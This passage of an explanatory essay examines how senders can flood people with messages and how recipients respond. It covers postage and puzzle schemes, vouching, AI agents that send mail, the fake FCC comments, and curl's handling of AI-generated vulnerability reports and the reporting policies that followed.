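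Requiring money or computing time from senders also burdens some people more than others. Fifty cents is trivial for a company but not for someone on a very low income, and a person without a way to pay online can't send anything. Laurie and Clayton note that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a fast PC of the time could take an hour or more on a handheld computer. Later puzzles that depended on memory speed reduced the gap between the slowest and fastest machines to a factor of four. A free allowance for each new sender would help, but only if one sender can't claim it many times under different identities.

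### Identity, reputation and vouching

Blocking a sender achieves little if the sender can return under another name. Loder and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick's result that newcomers have to "pay their dues" where new identities are easy to create and entry is free. A community can't tell an honest newcomer from a troublemaker with a new account, so it has to treat both with some suspicion.

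Vouching lets honest newcomers skip some of this. Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, has long required aspiring developers to find an existing developer to support their application. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, which applies a similar idea to code contributions. A project keeps a list of people its maintainers have vouched for, and software can turn away contributions from anyone else before a maintainer reads them. Maintainers can also denounce someone, and projects can use one another's lists.

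This works well against volume, because a person with 100 new accounts needs 100 vouches. But it favours people who already know someone in the project, and it does little against a patient attacker. No limit on volume would have stopped the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to the program and became a maintainer. In 2024, that account added a hidden way to break into computers that used it.

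### When the sender is an agent

The time it takes to write messages used to limit how many one person could send. An agent can write 400 emails, each fitted to its recipient, so removing duplicates works less well. Legitimate mail may increase too. A person looking for a plumber might write to three, while their agent could ask 50 for a quote. If everyone's agent did this, plumbers would get about 17 times as many enquiries for the same number of jobs.

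Agents could also make payment more practical. People dislike deciding whether a message is worth two cents, but software can follow a budget. At the input price used earlier, $8 per million tokens, reading a 1,500-token email costs the recipient's agent 1.2 cents. That is 240 times the 0.005 cents that Laurie and Clayton took as a typical price for sending a spam email in 2004. A charge that only covered this cost would make that kind of mass mailing unprofitable. It wouldn't stop someone with a grudge against one user, because 400 emails would cost the sender only $4.80.

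A limit per sender also has to apply to the person or company responsible for the agents. Otherwise, someone could start 1,000 agents and use 1,000 allowances.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments. In a 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

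Internet providers had funded a campaign that spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to them. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

The campaign's comments cost about 49 cents each, so one-cent postage on each comment would have raised its bill by only 2%. It would have cost the student $77,000, probably enough to deter someone acting alone. But postage would also have charged ordinary citizens for taking part in a public decision, so an agency can hardly use it.

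Sorting the comments worked better than counting them. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, separated the roughly 800,000 comments that weren't form letters or copies, and found that 99.7% of them opposed the repeal. The commission repealed the rules anyway. A US agency has to answer the significant arguments in the comments, however many people make them, but it doesn't have to follow the majority. If it groups the comments by argument, 8.5 million copies add almost nothing to its work. But a language model can now word each copy differently, which makes the grouping harder. Grouping also gives no extra weight to a form letter that a million real people chose to sign.

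### A reward for reports

The software project curl received both a flood of worthless messages and a flood of useful ones within a year. Its free program for transferring data has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. A small team handles reports of security flaws, and until the end of January 2026 curl paid a reward, called a bug bounty, to people who found real flaws.

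A bounty can make it profitable to send reports that are almost certainly invalid. If an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $500, the sender gains $4 on average. If the project required a $5 deposit and returned it only for valid reports, the sender would lose 95 cents on average. A careful researcher who was right half the time would lose an average of $2.50 in deposits per report and earn an average of $250 in rewards.

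The curl project tried other remedies before it removed the reward. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

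Stenberg wrote in October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), that the worthless reports had been practically gone since spring. But the total number of reports rose. By late May, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. These reports were also much better.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because AI tools for finding flaws also got better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change in the reports to March, a month after the rewards stopped. But people clearly still had reasons to send reports, because hundreds more arrived with no reward on offer. Every one of these in the months before October involved AI.

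### A flood of valid reports

A perfect filter would end a flood of worthless messages, but it does little against a flood of valid ones. On 5 November, curl received one automated email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in important free software. It listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
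|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A perfect filter for false reports would have removed four of the 45 and left 41 real problems. The team had fixed all but 11 of them by 18 November.

Filtering by importance would save more work, but someone has to judge importance first. The email called all 45 findings vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers agreed that five were. The reports were very long, so even dismissing one took time. Still, the maintainers couldn't safely ignore the scanner. In September, an Anthropic researcher had used it to find one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed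 it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

#### Sharing the work

curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public from 26 October, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. More serious flaws stay private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Each report still takes as much work, but more people can share it. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, which Stenberg sees no way to avoid.

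Labels show outsiders where they can help. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that each report starts with a label marking it for assessment, and anyone can argue for a different severity. Within a month, the policy seemed to be attracting help. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, reports many newcomers, some of whom were picking up public bug reports and proposing fixes. Stenberg was also spending more time reviewing those proposals, so some of the load had only moved to review.

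curl set a separate limit for code contributions after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, some from people who didn't seem to understand them. It cut the number of changes each contributor may have waiting for review to two. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, the limit applies to everyone, whether or not they use AI. The rule suits a flood of mixed quality because it makes people finish earlier work before sending more.

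#### Postponing and refusing

To let its maintainers rest, curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July except from customers with a paid support contract. The pause amounted to a charge for priority, and people who couldn't pay had to wait until August. If Anthropic's researcher had found the serious flaw in early July, the report might have waited a month.

A shorter delay is easier to defend. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, describes another batch of 25 findings from the scanner, all of which the sender had rated low. The team postponed them until after a release four days later. The risk was small because people rarely understate the flaws they report.

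curl also considered dismissing every low-severity report. But real vulnerabilities receive a public identifier, called a CVE, and if curl refused to issue one, the reporter could appeal and another body might issue it instead. The team has therefore raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. A flaw that needs a bizarre combination of settings is now more likely to count as an ordinary bug, which spares companies around the world an urgent update.

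#### Asking more of the sender

Stenberg also asks reporters to include a short introduction in their own words, a program that reproduces the flaw, and if possible a fix. The program resembles Dwork and Naor's puzzle because it is harder to write than to run, but the work is useful to the recipient. Requiring a program no longer limits the number of reports, because writing one used to be complicated and now takes a prompt or two. The requirement is still worth having because it saves the maintainers work, and an inbox agent could ask strangers for something similar, such as an invoice number that software can check against the user's records.

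### Choosing which vulnerabilities to analyse

The same problem exists on a much larger scale. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

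The US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity scores and affected products to these records, which many organisations use to decide what to fix first. In April 2026, the agency that runs it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, stopped trying to analyse every one. It now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws that the US cybersecurity agency lists as already exploited
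- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in software that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical

The database still lists the others but doesn't schedule them for analysis, although anyone can request it for a particular flaw.

Reporters can't easily manipulate these rules, because none of them depends on how serious a report makes the flaw sound. The exploited group should also stay manageable. At 1.4% of 100,000, it would contain about 1,400 flaws a year, or about four a day, and the official list may be shorter than VulnCheck's. But waiting for exploitation does not protect the first victims. A flaw in software that only small businesses or other countries use may also wait indefinitely, unless someone knows to ask.

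After a flaw is analysed, someone still has to fix it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. In a critical review covered by Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were marked as fixed.

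The figure may make the situation look worse than it is. Some of the reports were probably recent, the ledger may have been missing some fixes, and some of the flaws may be as minor as most of those in curl. But the figure fits curl's experience that AI has made flaws much easier to find than to fix. Anthropic's scanner suggested fixes for many of its findings, but only a few were almost exactly what curl needed. For most of the rest, a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. A sender could therefore help by sending fewer findings at a time, starting with the most serious, and including a tested fix for each.
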